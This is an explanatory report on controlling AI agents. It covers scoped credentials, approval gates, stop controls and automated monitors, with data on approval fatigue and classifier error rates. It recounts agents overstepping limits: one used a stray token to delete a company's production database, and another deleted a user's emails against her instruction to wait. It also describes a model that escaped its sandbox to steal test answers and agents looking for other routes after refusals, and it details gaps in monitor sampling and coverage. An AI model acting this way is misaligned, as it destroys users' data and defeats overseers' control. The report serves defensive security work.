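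The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in staging when it hit a credential mismatch. Without asking anyone, it set out to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume on Railway. It found the token it needed in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove custom web domains, but it could also delete volumes. The agent sent one authenticated command to Railway's API, and Railway deleted the volume, which held both the live database and its backups. By Crane's account, this took nine seconds.

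The newest backup that Crane could recover was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect their cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data.

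Railway recovered the data, and Abdelwahab reports that PocketOS got all of it back. Railway keeps disaster backups at another site, whether or not customers set up their own, and Kaya and colleagues attribute the recovery to the provider's backups. Abdelwahab explains that anyone who deleted a volume from Railway's dashboard already had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions through the API took effect immediately. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to the API and delayed the deletion of backups.

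The agent had written instructions against destructive actions. When Crane asked for an explanation, it quoted a rule against running "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user requested them, and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This explanation is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because the model produced it after the event. But the quoted rule does show how a written prohibition can fail to cover a harmful action. Git manages versions of source code, and deleting a storage volume is not a git command, so an agent could have obeyed the rule and still deleted the database. Crane concluded that system prompts are "advisory, not enforcing" and called for enforcement in the provider's API and token system.

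Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether a safer token was available. Crane writes that every Railway token was in effect a master key and that customers had asked for narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab replies that customers could choose a token for a whole account, one workspace or one project, and could restrict a project token to one environment. Crane's token had the widest scope. Abdelwahab concedes that the choice was not obvious when creating a token, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* interprets the post as admitting some fault.

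The disagreement is partly about two kinds of restriction. Those three tokens differ in where they work, but Crane wanted a token limited to certain operations. If the custom domains belonged to the live service, a token restricted to the live environment might still have been able to delete that service's volume.

### Would narrower credentials have prevented it?

*We built agents to act on their own*, by the security vendor Zenity, argues that restricting the agent's credentials would not have stopped it from wiping the live volume, because it used a token nobody had given it. An agent that can read files and settings can pick up keys that nobody meant it to have. Zenity would therefore block the action itself, since wiping the volume was outside the agent's task, whichever key authorised it.

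This objection is sound if a deployer restricts only the credentials it issues to the agent, so least privilege should apply to every key the agent can reach. If the token in that file could have changed only web domains, the agent could not have used it to delete anything of value. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) lists access to overly broad or long-lived credentials among six recurring gaps between what coding agents are supposed to do and what they can do. A CVE is an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws, and these gaps often involve no flaw that a software update could fix. The paper's preferred remedy is to change the agent's effective authority or the path its actions take.

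However, a company has to find every reachable key before it can restrict them all, and developers keep creating new ones. A 2026 survey cited in *Agent Authenticator* found 24,008 secrets, 2,117 of them valid, in Model Context Protocol configuration files on public GitHub. A company that misses one broad token has the same problem as PocketOS. Companies therefore also need a limit on the action itself, and have to decide where to put it.

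A filter in the agent's harness would have had to detect a deletion inside a general-purpose web command. A rule in Railway's service applies to every request, from any program with any token. The 48-hour delay is one such rule, and it gives someone time to cancel the deletion. A network restriction might also have worked if the staging task didn't need to connect to Railway's API. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026) likewise places the failure at two layers, because the agent could reach a broad token and the provider stored the backups where the same command would delete them.

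Abdelwahab recommends that agents use Railway's newer connection, which offers short-lived tokens, predefined tools and access only to the projects a user selects. The connection restricts only what an agent does through it, and an agent can still bypass it by using an old token on the same disk, so his claim that an agent using the connection cannot go rogue is too strong.

Agents sometimes look for another route after a refusal. In one of Kaya and colleagues' tests with small models, agents had to delete a table or similar data set, but their accounts lacked permission. In 127 of 288 trials, the agents guessed at administrators' identities, though they never found the planted superuser's credential. The databases rejected every guess, but only because no default administrator password worked.

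### Restraint through training

Some AI developers also want to train models to respect limits without being forced to. On 14 September 2026, Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for the models it develops. Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026) reports that the code requires a model to stay within its authorised scope and use only the access its task needs. The model must not escalate its access, bypass restrictions in its environment, hide traces of its actions from human auditors or continue after its authorisation expires. Users and the businesses that deploy the models cannot override these requirements.

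Under Microsoft's draft AI code, a model should fail a task that it can complete only by breaking a rule, according to Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else*. Reuters' *Microsoft drafts AI code to keep all future systems under human control* adds that the draft treats any violation as a failure. This could matter a great deal in training, because a model that is rewarded for finishing a task, no matter how, can learn to work around restrictions. A model that had learned to accept failure should have stopped at PocketOS's credential mismatch and reported it.

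The best argument for training is that it could work where nobody has set a limit. In OpenAI's invoice example, a payment service that checks only the vendor and the amount would pay for the subscription renewal, but a model that understands the purpose of its work might refer the decision to someone.

There is no evidence yet on how well Microsoft's code works. Microsoft had not trained any model on the draft at the time of publication. It planned to revise the text after six weeks of public comment and use the new version to guide development from 2027.

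Security engineers would answer that training makes violations rarer but doesn't change the worst action an agent can complete. If training reduces violations to one task in 10,000, a company whose agents perform 50,000 tasks a day should still expect about five violations a day, and any of them could use all the access the agent has. The rate could be higher under attack, because attackers look for inputs that cause violations. PocketOS was already running what Crane calls the flagship model, with explicit safety rules. Microsoft also plans guardrails and monitoring for its models rather than relying on training alone. Training is most valuable where permissions can't be set to allow proper actions and block improper ones, but it is a poor reason to leave an agent with a destructive permission it doesn't need.

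### Where the standards stand

Companies can build most of Emily's workflow from general-purpose standards. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published OAuth Token Exchange in 2020 and Rich Authorization Requests in 2023. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published final guidance on zero trust architecture, in which a system doesn't trust a request just because it comes from inside the company's network.

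Standards written for agents are less advanced. OpenAI's August 2026 guide lists the IETF document *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, by Kasselman and colleagues, as an individual draft, which is a work in progress and not an IETF standard. NIST has an AI Agent Standards Initiative and has published an analysis of responses to its questions about agent security. Vuppala cites tenets that NIST has proposed for managing agents' identities, one of which would separate the component that decides what to attempt from the one that decides what is allowed.

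The security organisation OWASP has published a list of ten leading risks for agentic applications in 2026. Its separate list for language-model applications includes Excessive Agency, which *The Vulnerability With No CVE* uses as one of the sources for its six gaps. These lists help a team find problems, but they don't define a format that one company's agent and another company's application could use to exchange and check permissions.

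Current practice is weak only partly because there is no agent standard. *Agent Authenticator* cites an analysis in which only 8.5% of Model Context Protocol servers used OAuth, although OAuth was available long before the protocol. Many developers still find it easier to paste a fixed key into a file.

### Failures and costs

An enforced limit is itself software, so it can have flaws or be misconfigured. Zenity recounts how an OpenAI model, during a cybersecurity evaluation with reduced safeguards, used a previously unknown flaw to escape its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. The model then broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the test answers. In three incidents at Anthropic, a model needed no such flaw, because somebody had left a supposedly sealed environment connected to the internet. Karliner notes that OpenAI's evaluation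 was not typical of how companies use agents. But researchers at Karliner's company presented seven cases in which popular coding tools failed to contain agents, after a restricted agent interacted with trusted software outside its sandbox. For example, an agent might write a settings file that an unrestricted program later runs. A team therefore has to test both the sandbox and every program that acts on the agent's output.

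Permissions can also be too coarse for the task. Kaya and colleagues found that MongoDB's built-in role for reading and writing data also allows a user to drop a collection, MongoDB's equivalent of a table. Administrators have to build a custom role to prevent that. In Apache Kafka, which organises streams of messages into topics, the same permission covers deleting some records and the whole topic. Even a permission to delete individual rows allows an agent to delete the wrong ones, which is one reason least privilege protected some databases much better than others in the study's tests.

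These limits also need upkeep. A read-only connector may gain the ability to write after an update, and OpenAI advises blocking the new action until the connector's owner has reviewed it. Each agent also needs an identity and each tool an owner, and someone has to change the rules when the work changes.

People may also bypass the limits when these interrupt their work. OpenAI warns that controls which make legitimate work difficult can push users towards tools with less oversight. Abdelwahab describes Crane's token, a milder case, as the product of the path of least resistance. To reduce the temptation, OpenAI recommends telling operators which limit blocked a task and what evidence would justify an exception. It also suggests starting with a narrow purpose and widening the agent's access once the team has evidence that the limits work.

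Zenity objects that a hard block ends the task and hands it back to a person. It proposes pausing the action, telling the agent what is wrong and letting it find another way. Zenity sells products for controlling agents, so it has an interest in this argument, but its proposal is compatible with a strict limit. In Vuppala's example, the application refuses the agent's attempt to grant access. The agent then tells Emily that her request still needs approval and offers a backup approver if company policy names one. If that approver takes two days to reply, her customer review will be over, and next time she may ask a colleague to share a password.

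## The case for human approval before consequential actions

Emily's request went to an approver because the dashboard had no setting for judging whether her reason was good enough. People who favour human approval start from cases like hers. An enforced limit checks a request against conditions written beforehand, and some harmful actions meet all of them.

*Anatomy of an agent incident*, an article by the security vendor Arcjet, describes a hypothetical attack on a support agent that can look up suppliers, update their details and submit payments. An attacker who has been reading the company's mailbox poses as a supplier in a message to the agent, quotes a real invoice number and says that the supplier has changed banks. The agent finds the supplier, enters the new account and pays the invoice. It has permission for all three steps, and the amount is correct. A clerk who had to approve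 the new account could have checked it by phoning the supplier on a number already on file.

The strongest argument for human approval is that few actions need it. Most of an agent's work is reading, searching and drafting, and people can correct mistakes in it later. If a person decides only on the few actions that nobody can undo, the agent keeps nearly all its speed, and the company still gets human judgement where an error would be permanent.

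### Rawat's grid

Rawat's article on the PocketOS deletion offers a grid for choosing which actions need human approval. The grid sorts everything an agent can do by whether someone can reverse it and whether the agent acts alone.

| | Reversible | Irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acts alone | Let it run: search, retrieve, summarise, draft | Never allow |
| A person confirms first | Acceptable, though the stakes are low either way | Always require, with no exceptions |

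Rawat puts the PocketOS and Replit deletions in the "never allow" cell, along with Air Canada's chatbot, whose promises about bereavement fares turned out to bind the airline.

An action's place in the grid can depend on the route the agent takes. At the time of the PocketOS deletion, for example, Railway's customers could undo a deletion made from the dashboard but not one made through the API. A team therefore has to classify each route separately. Not every reversible action is low-stakes. A shop can correct altered order amounts only if somebody notices them before it bills the customers.

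### How an approval gate works

An approval gate is a point where the agent must stop until a person approves the action. In the supplier example, the gate belongs before the change of bank account. Rawat builds one with the interrupt function in LangGraph, a software library for building agents. The function halts the program and passes on the proposed action. Arcjet recommends putting the check inside the tool's own code, because a background job may start a payment without going through a gateway.

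The program then saves its state, including the work done so far and the exact call it was about to make. The approver may answer in two minutes or two days, and the agent doesn't have to keep running in the meantime.

The approver needs to see the action's effect and destination. The clerk would learn almost nothing from "Update supplier record". A useful screen would show the old account, the new one and any payments waiting to go to it, along with the email requesting the change. The harness should take these details from the call rather than from the agent's description, because an agent misled by the attacker's email would also describe the change as routine.

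Approval has to come from somewhere the agent can't write to. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya et al., 2026) proposes a scheme that pays users when an agent breaks a recorded promise, which requires reliable evidence of approval. The harness records who or what made the approval decision and which call it covers. A verifier later checks that the approval came before the call and that the session, tool and inputs match. Permission to send one email to Alice doesn't cover another recipient or a changed message. The scheme assumes that the agent can't fabricate approvals, which the deployer has to ensure, for example by keeping the approver's credentials out of the agent's reach.

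Once a person approves a call, the harness reloads the saved state, confirms that the call hasn't changed and runs it. If the person refuses, the agent may try to achieve the same result another way. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several requests, watched the agent continue by a different approach, and couldn't tell whether it still respected the boundary. The approval requirement therefore has to cover every action that could produce the same effect.

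Reviewing an agent's work after it finishes is too late to stop a consequential action. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that most agents at the time ran from start to finish and left users to inspect the result, by which point the supplier payment would already have gone out.

### An instruction to wait

In February 2026, an AI agent deleted more than 200 emails belonging to Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, without her approval. She was using OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own computers to manage email and calendars. According to TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026), she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox, but it began deleting emails when she used it on her real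 one.

Yue messaged the agent from her phone to tell it to stop, but it carried on, and she had to run to the computer to end it. Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, reports that she called this a "rookie mistake".

Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok* reports that Yue attributes the failure to compaction. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so when a conversation grows too long, the harness replaces older parts with a summary. Yue believes that the larger inbox triggered compaction and that the summary left out her instruction. Whatever the cause, her approval rule was only a sentence in the conversation, and the agent's connection to the mailbox accepted deletions with or without it. The agent's weeks of good behaviour on the test inbox didn't show that anything enforced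 the rule, because they hadn't tested what would happen without the instruction. If the harness or the mail service had held each deletion until Yue confirmed it, the agent could not have deleted email without her approval, even after losing the instruction.

### Anthropic's study of agent autonomy

The main evidence that irreversible actions are rare comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). The company randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public API, through which other companies' software uses its models. A tool call is one request to use a tool, such as sending an email. Anthropic's model Claude judged each call from the surrounding instructions and conversation.

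Only 0.8% of the calls appeared irreversible. About 73% appeared to have some human involvement, and 80% came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval. Claude found some human involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

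The company also studied whole sessions of Claude Code, its programming agent. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts.

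Anthropic interprets the two trends as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in. It argues that a rule requiring approval of every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer, which is consistent with the case for requiring approval for only a few actions. But full auto-approval also removes the approval step for irreversible actions, so many experienced users weren't working the way Rawat recommends. Anthropic also acknowledges that these users may have interrupted more because they were attempting harder tasks.

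Anthropic could see only its own customers' traffic and had to judge each API call separately because it couldn't link calls into sessions. Claude sometimes detected a person where there was none, so the figures for human involvement are upper bounds, though some customers may have had human reviewers whom Anthropic couldn't see. Claude also couldn't always distinguish real actions from tests. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where people can test work and often restore earlier versions, so the share of irreversible actions may well be higher in customer service or finance.

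### What the 0.8% leaves out

Rawat concludes that if engineers design the 0.8% correctly, the rest "takes care of itself". The study can't support that, because it measured how often irreversible calls occur but not how much harm each kind of call causes.

Rawat's article contains counterexamples. The support system's misfiled security incident would have taken seconds to correct, but nobody noticed the error for days. In another case, three agents judged whether a customer was eligible for a refund, and the program accepted the most confident answer. That answer was wrong, and the breach of policy continued undetected for three weeks. A gate for irreversible actions would not have caught the misfiled incident, and might have caught the refund only if the company counted refunds as irreversible.

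Even when the last step is the irreversible one, the problem may start much earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file. Some steps later, it asks to send report.csv to the auditor. A gate on outgoing files stops the agent at the right moment, but a reviewer who sees only that request has no reason to refuse it, because the recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary.

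Even a small share of calls can require many approvals. If irreversible calls occurred independently at a rate of 0.8%, a task with 100 calls would have a 55% chance of containing at least one. A company whose agents made 50,000 calls a day would have about 400 to approve daily. The approval gate must also identify these calls before they run. If the PocketOS agent really misclassified its deletion as affecting only staging, a gate that relied on the agent's own assessment might not have stopped it.

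### Do people read what they approve?

The main objection to approval gates is that people who get many requests stop reading them, which researchers call approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, which suggests they think harder about a course of action than about a single command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

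The August article also describes an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through a coding session, the research firm replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own files at stake, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also published the result to explain why it was making automated review the default. The decline over a session is still what fatigue would produce, but fatigue can't explain all the approvals, since about five testers in six approved the dangerous command even early in a session.

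Approval prompts are part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. In a preliminary study of 12 people, *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found that oversight often lapsed without the user noticing.

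Reviewers did better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). Participants from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions and allowed 94.1% of the actions the task required. Some of the overreach was mild. For example, 30 of the 34 approved a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, and excluding that call raises the share blocked to about 68%. But 12 of the 34 let the agent read private messages, and 12 let it permanently delete an old timesheet.

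Yan used only 18 prompts, and they described each action in plain language. This may explain part of the gap between these results and Anthropic's, although the participants, tasks and definition of a bad action also differed.

Supervision can have drawbacks even when it works. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants completed eight tasks alone and supervised Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses websites, on eight. The sites contained designs meant to manipulate visitors. Hossain and colleagues report that supervising an agent helped people avoid the manipulation but narrowed their attention and demanded more mental effort.

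### Fewer prompts, better descriptions and a second reviewer

Supporters of approval reply that companies ask for it too often. Arcjet advises keeping the gated set small enough that reviewers read the requests. Yan's results suggest that this isn't enough. In one group, a model allowed eight routine actions automatically and referred ten to the participant, including all seven that overstepped. People approved 46.1% of those seven, compared with 40.3% in the group that saw every action. A third group wrote rules in advance and received 10.9 prompts on average. It chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules and approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions it was asked about. Eighteen prompts are probably too few to cause much fatigue, so the study is weak evidence about a reviewer who receives 200.

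Software could also learn which requests a person would approve. Help Net Security's *How researchers are teaching AI agents to ask for permission* describes a system that predicted people's decisions about sharing data with about 85% accuracy, and over 94% for high-confidence predictions. But about 90% of the participants had shared information that the task didn't need in at least some scenarios, so a system that copies their choices will also share too much.

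Better descriptions have stronger support. Hossain and colleagues gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them harmful, and varied what the reviewers saw.

| What reviewers saw | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the call as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
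| Also the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

In the invoice case, the last version shows the instruction to send totals only next to a note that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows. Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. Whether organising it helped further is uncertain, because the credible interval for that difference includes zero. Reviewers still approved almost a quarter of the harmful requests, in a test where half of all requests were harmful. They would probably be less alert in a job where nearly every request is legitimate. At 33 seconds each, carefully reading the 400 daily approvals in the earlier example would also take nearly four hours.

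Even the full text of a programming agent's command may not show what the command will do. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) show a command that removes temporary files in one project but deletes the source code and its history in another, because its effect depends on a file in the project. Their system first runs each command in an isolated copy and reports what happened. One report showed that a script for checking software dependencies had read a file of credentials and tried to connect to outside addresses. An AI model reviewed the reports in their experiments, so the results don't establish how much the reports would help a person. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that approval prompts should also show whether the user can recover from the action.

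The remaining reply is to add a second reviewer. If two people each caught 13.6% of dangerous commands and their mistakes were independent, together they would catch about 25%. The real gain would be smaller, because two tired engineers reading the same unclear prompt would probably make many of the same mistakes. A reviewer with different information or interests is more useful. In the supplier example, that could be a finance clerk with no stake in closing the support ticket.

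Some engineers already review an agent's actions more closely when other people would bear the consequences. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer, Kai, who uses automated review for all his own coding but checks each action himself when the agent's work affects other teams. Despite its testers' results, Anthropic recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

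### Stopping an agent mid-task

Approval before an action doesn't prevent harm that the approver fails to recognise, or harm from an action that nobody thought to require approval for. In an essay published on 10 October 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued that an authorised person should also always be able to pause or shut down a model in the middle of a task (Mijares Torres, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella calls for 'emergency brake' on advanced AI*).

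Nadella argues that engineers can trace the behaviour of conventional software to particular lines of code, but can't attribute a model's output to specific training data or settings. Companies nevertheless give models sensitive data and let them take critical actions. Financial Express' *'Insider risks'* quotes him as saying that models are insider risks "not because they are necessarily malicious", but because any capable actor with access can make mistakes or be compromised. He concludes that a company should assume the model is compromised and contain it from the start.

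The brake is one part of that containment. NDTV Profit's *'AI Models Must Be Governed Like Insider Threats'* (2026) lists seven principles from the essay. One is that a separate model or independent mechanism should help verify any high-impact action. Another is that a model must not be able to grant itself permissions or override its safeguards, because an agent that could do so could also disable the brake.

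A brake is useful only while there is still harm to prevent. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, too fast for anyone to use a brake, so it needed a gate or a delay. A brake suits harm that accumulates, such as the shop's false refunds or Yue's vanishing emails, provided somebody is watching and the control works without the agent's cooperation. Yue was watching, but from her phone she could only send the agent another message. If she had been able to revoke its access to the mailbox from there, the deletions would have stopped whether or not it obeyed her.

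## The case for letting agents act under automated monitoring

It is difficult to watch an agent closely enough to stop it if it works through the night. Kai, the engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who checks by hand whatever affects other teams, started an agent at 10 p.m. It ran until 5 a.m. and left him three proposed code changes. He was using auto mode, in which software reviews Claude Code's actions in place of the user. Anthropic reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default. People couldn't review that much work one action at a time. Careful review took 33 seconds per action in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, and at that rate 10,000 actions would take 92 hours.

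Supporters of monitoring want software to examine every action and call a person only when something looks wrong. Their best evidence is the experiment in which Anthropic's paid testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands, and that its block rate didn't fall as sessions went on. It blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers refused only six that it would have allowed.

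A monitor can also take context into account, which a fixed limit can't. In one case at Anthropic, someone asked an agent to set up read-only access to billing data, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control of the account. Auto mode blocked the action because the role went far beyond the request.

### Blocking, alerting and reviewing

What a monitor can prevent depends on when it examines an action. A blocking monitor holds each action until it has approved or rejected it, so it can prevent even a deletion or disclosure that would take one second. But it has to decide quickly, using only what has happened so far, and each false alarm interrupts legitimate work.

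An alerting monitor lets the action run and notifies someone if it looks wrong. It can't prevent the first harmful action, but it can help people prevent the next one. In the refund shop without a cumulative cap, the shop would lose $4,000 before an alert at one minute, then another $60,000 during the fifteen minutes the engineer took to respond. A faster monitor would save little unless the engineer also responded faster.

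A reviewing monitor checks the records after a run ends, so it can't prevent anything in that run, but it can expose a bad permission before the next one and help the company identify whom to warn. It can also find patterns that no single action reveals. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on Anthropic's own risk assessment, describes attackers who used stolen accounts or keys against Anthropic's customers. Anthropic caught several of them only by looking across many requests over time.

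### What the records must contain

Every kind of monitor needs records, and so do the people who respond to its alarms. OpenAI lists the minimum to collect. The right-hand column applies that list to one false refund in the invented shop.

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Who or what started the work | The case system, after a customer's complaint |
| The agent and its task | Refund agent, second copy, settling that complaint |
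| Relevant context and policy | A reference to the complaint; the rule against duplicate refunds |
| Action and destination | Refund of $200 to the customer's card |
| Approvals and enforcement decisions | Allowed by the payment service, as within the limit; no approval required |
| Result and effect | Payment completed; second refund for the same order |
| Link to other security records | The payment service's transaction number |

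The mistake is visible only in the log entry that records the effect. If the log ended with the payment service's decision, it would show a permitted refund by an authorised agent.

A gateway's log shows which actions the agent attempted through the gateway and with what authority. The log on the machine running the agent shows the state of that machine and its programs at the time. The harness log can help identify the purpose of an action and the credentials the agent used.

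An incident like the one at PocketOS shows why a company needs all three logs. If an agent finds a stray key and sends a deletion command straight to a cloud provider, the gateway logs nothing. The device's log could show that a program opened the file with the key and then connected to the provider. The harness log could contain the command and the agent's plan, although the plan is only the model's own account. Investigators need the provider's records to confirm that it carried out the deletion. OpenAI wants responders to be able to distinguish an unsafe attempt that a control blocked from one that took effect.

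Recording everything creates another risk, because a log full of customers' messages is sensitive. OpenAI therefore recommends keeping references and decisions while minimising or redacting the content.

The records also have to remain available if the monitor fails. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological misuse were off for contractors who rate its models' answers. The setting that disabled the filters also disabled the log of what they would have flagged, so nothing reached a reviewer. The company could investigate later only because it had kept transcripts separately. It found no concerning misuse, but The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* quotes its admission that other, similar problems are now more likely. The case involved people chatting with a model, but a company could make the same mistake with an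 agent.

The cause of an incident may remain unknown if there is no record of it. ai.rud.is describes an Anthropic employee's agent that started other agents with their permission checks switched off, one of which deleted a large number of computing jobs. Anthropic believes that agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this because no monitoring covered those agents.

### Stopping an agent and revoking its credentials

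After an alarm, the person on duty may have to stop the agent and revoke its credentials. OpenAI treats these as separate operations because doing one does not accomplish the other. If the refund shop's engineer only halts the agent, its payment token remains valid, and another copy of the agent or a program it has handed work to may keep making payments. If she only disables the token, the agent can still email customers and close their cases, and payments the service has already accepted may also go through.

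A service that issues credentials can stop issuing them, but tokens already in use keep working until they expire or the receiving system rejects them. Short lifetimes limit the damage if somebody overlooks a token. In the uncapped refund shop, an overlooked token that expires after ten minutes could cost at most another $40,000.

OpenAI advises responders to revoke the narrowest authority affected and then verify that any work the agent delegated has stopped. Software may carry out containment steps that have limited effects and that people have approved beforehand, but people should decide how to handle serious or ambiguous incidents. The shop might let a monitor halt one copy of the agent automatically, but have a manager decide whether to shut down all refunds during a busy holiday week.

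### Anthropic's changes of August 2026

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed the three incidents in which models reached real systems from test environments that should have been sealed. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes what the company changed. Anthropic built a classifier, a model that sorts actions into categories, to watch tests as they run. If the model being tested aggressively probes its environment, tries to escape or unexpectedly gains internet access, the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

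The company added a similar classifier to higher-risk training, modified to avoid giving models an incentive to evade it. It extended its after-the-fact review to most other internal use of agents built on its most advanced models. It also asked outside organisations that test unreleased models with reduced safeguards to monitor each run continuously. Their monitor needs information about which targets and actions the exercise allows, since breaking into a computer may be the assignment.

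Anthropic admits that its earlier work on monitoring overlooked evaluations, especially those run by other organisations. It watched some high-risk tests live, but generally only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

Even an excellent monitor can miss harmful actions if it examines only a sample of traffic. ai.rud.is lists the sampling rates for Anthropic's internal traffic before the changes. One monitor examined 25% of the consequential actions by common coding agents, 0.2% of other traffic in which models used tools, and about 0.02% of the rest. At 0.2%, an isolated harmful action has a 1 in 500 chance of being examined.

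Critics doubt that the company would have noticed by itself. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi points out that it noticed only because of a review prompted by events at OpenAI. A letter from the office of US Representative Casar puts the delay at roughly three months.

Anthropic later tested its monitors on the transcripts of the three incidents. The new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably, which is encouraging but limited evidence because Anthropic had built them in response to those incidents. Auto mode, designed for ordinary coding, would have blocked 66% of the actions in one incident and 55% in another, probably enough to stop both. In the third, it would have blocked only 7%. That run looked like a normal security exercise, which auto mode's instructions allowed.

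Another set of classifiers, which stops customers from using Claude for cyberattacks, would have blocked all three runs. Anthropic doesn't use it in security tests because it would also block the work the tests are meant to measure.

The company also searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude read the 9.2 million that this search selected. It found nothing else as serious as the four incidents it already knew about, one of which an earlier, narrower search had missed. A company that keeps its records can therefore review far more than a sample, though by then the harm has happened.

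### Error rates over 10,000 actions

Auto mode is the best-documented blocking monitor for agents. It doesn't check read-only actions or edits to files inside the user's project, which people can review and reverse later. A classifier checks most other actions, including shell commands and calls to outside services.

According to Anthropic, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision. It also doesn't receive the files and web pages the agent has read, because an attacker may have planted instructions in them. A fast first stage decides whether to allow or block an action, and leans towards blocking. If it decides to block, a second stage reasons about the same material and may reverse the decision. When an action is blocked, the agent is told why and can look for a safer way. After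 three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system stops the agent and asks the user to step in. If no user is present, it ends the process.

Anthropic tested the whole system on three sets of actions. The system wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by agents working for the company's employees. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside.

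What these rates mean in practice depends on how many actions are harmful, which nobody knows for a given deployment. If *h* is the harmful share, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

share of blocks that are correct = *h*(1 − *m*) ÷ [*h*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *h*)*f*]

The table uses 17% for *m* and 0.4% for *f*, with three assumed values of *h*.

| Assumed harmful share | Harmful actions in 10,000 | Blocked | Missed | Harmless actions blocked | Correct blocks |
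|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 83 | 17 | 40 | 68% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 8.3 | 1.7 | 40 | 17% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 40 | 2% |

The monitor wrongly blocks only one harmless action in 250, but if one action in 1,000 is harmful, about five blocks in six are false alarms. This would be intolerable if each block paged an engineer. In auto mode, the agent usually only has to make one more attempt after a false alarm, and the user may never see the block.

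The second stage makes this possible. The first stage alone would wrongly block about 850 of the 10,000 actions and miss an average of 0.7 of the ten harmful ones. Adding the second stage removes about 810 of those false alarms but lets roughly one more harmful action through. That may be a good trade if the harmful action is deleting a test file, but not if it is deleting a customer database.

The 17% miss rate is uncertain because it comes from about nine misses out of 52. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%, so the system might miss as few as one harmful action in ten or as many as one in three. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but misjudged the user's consent. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

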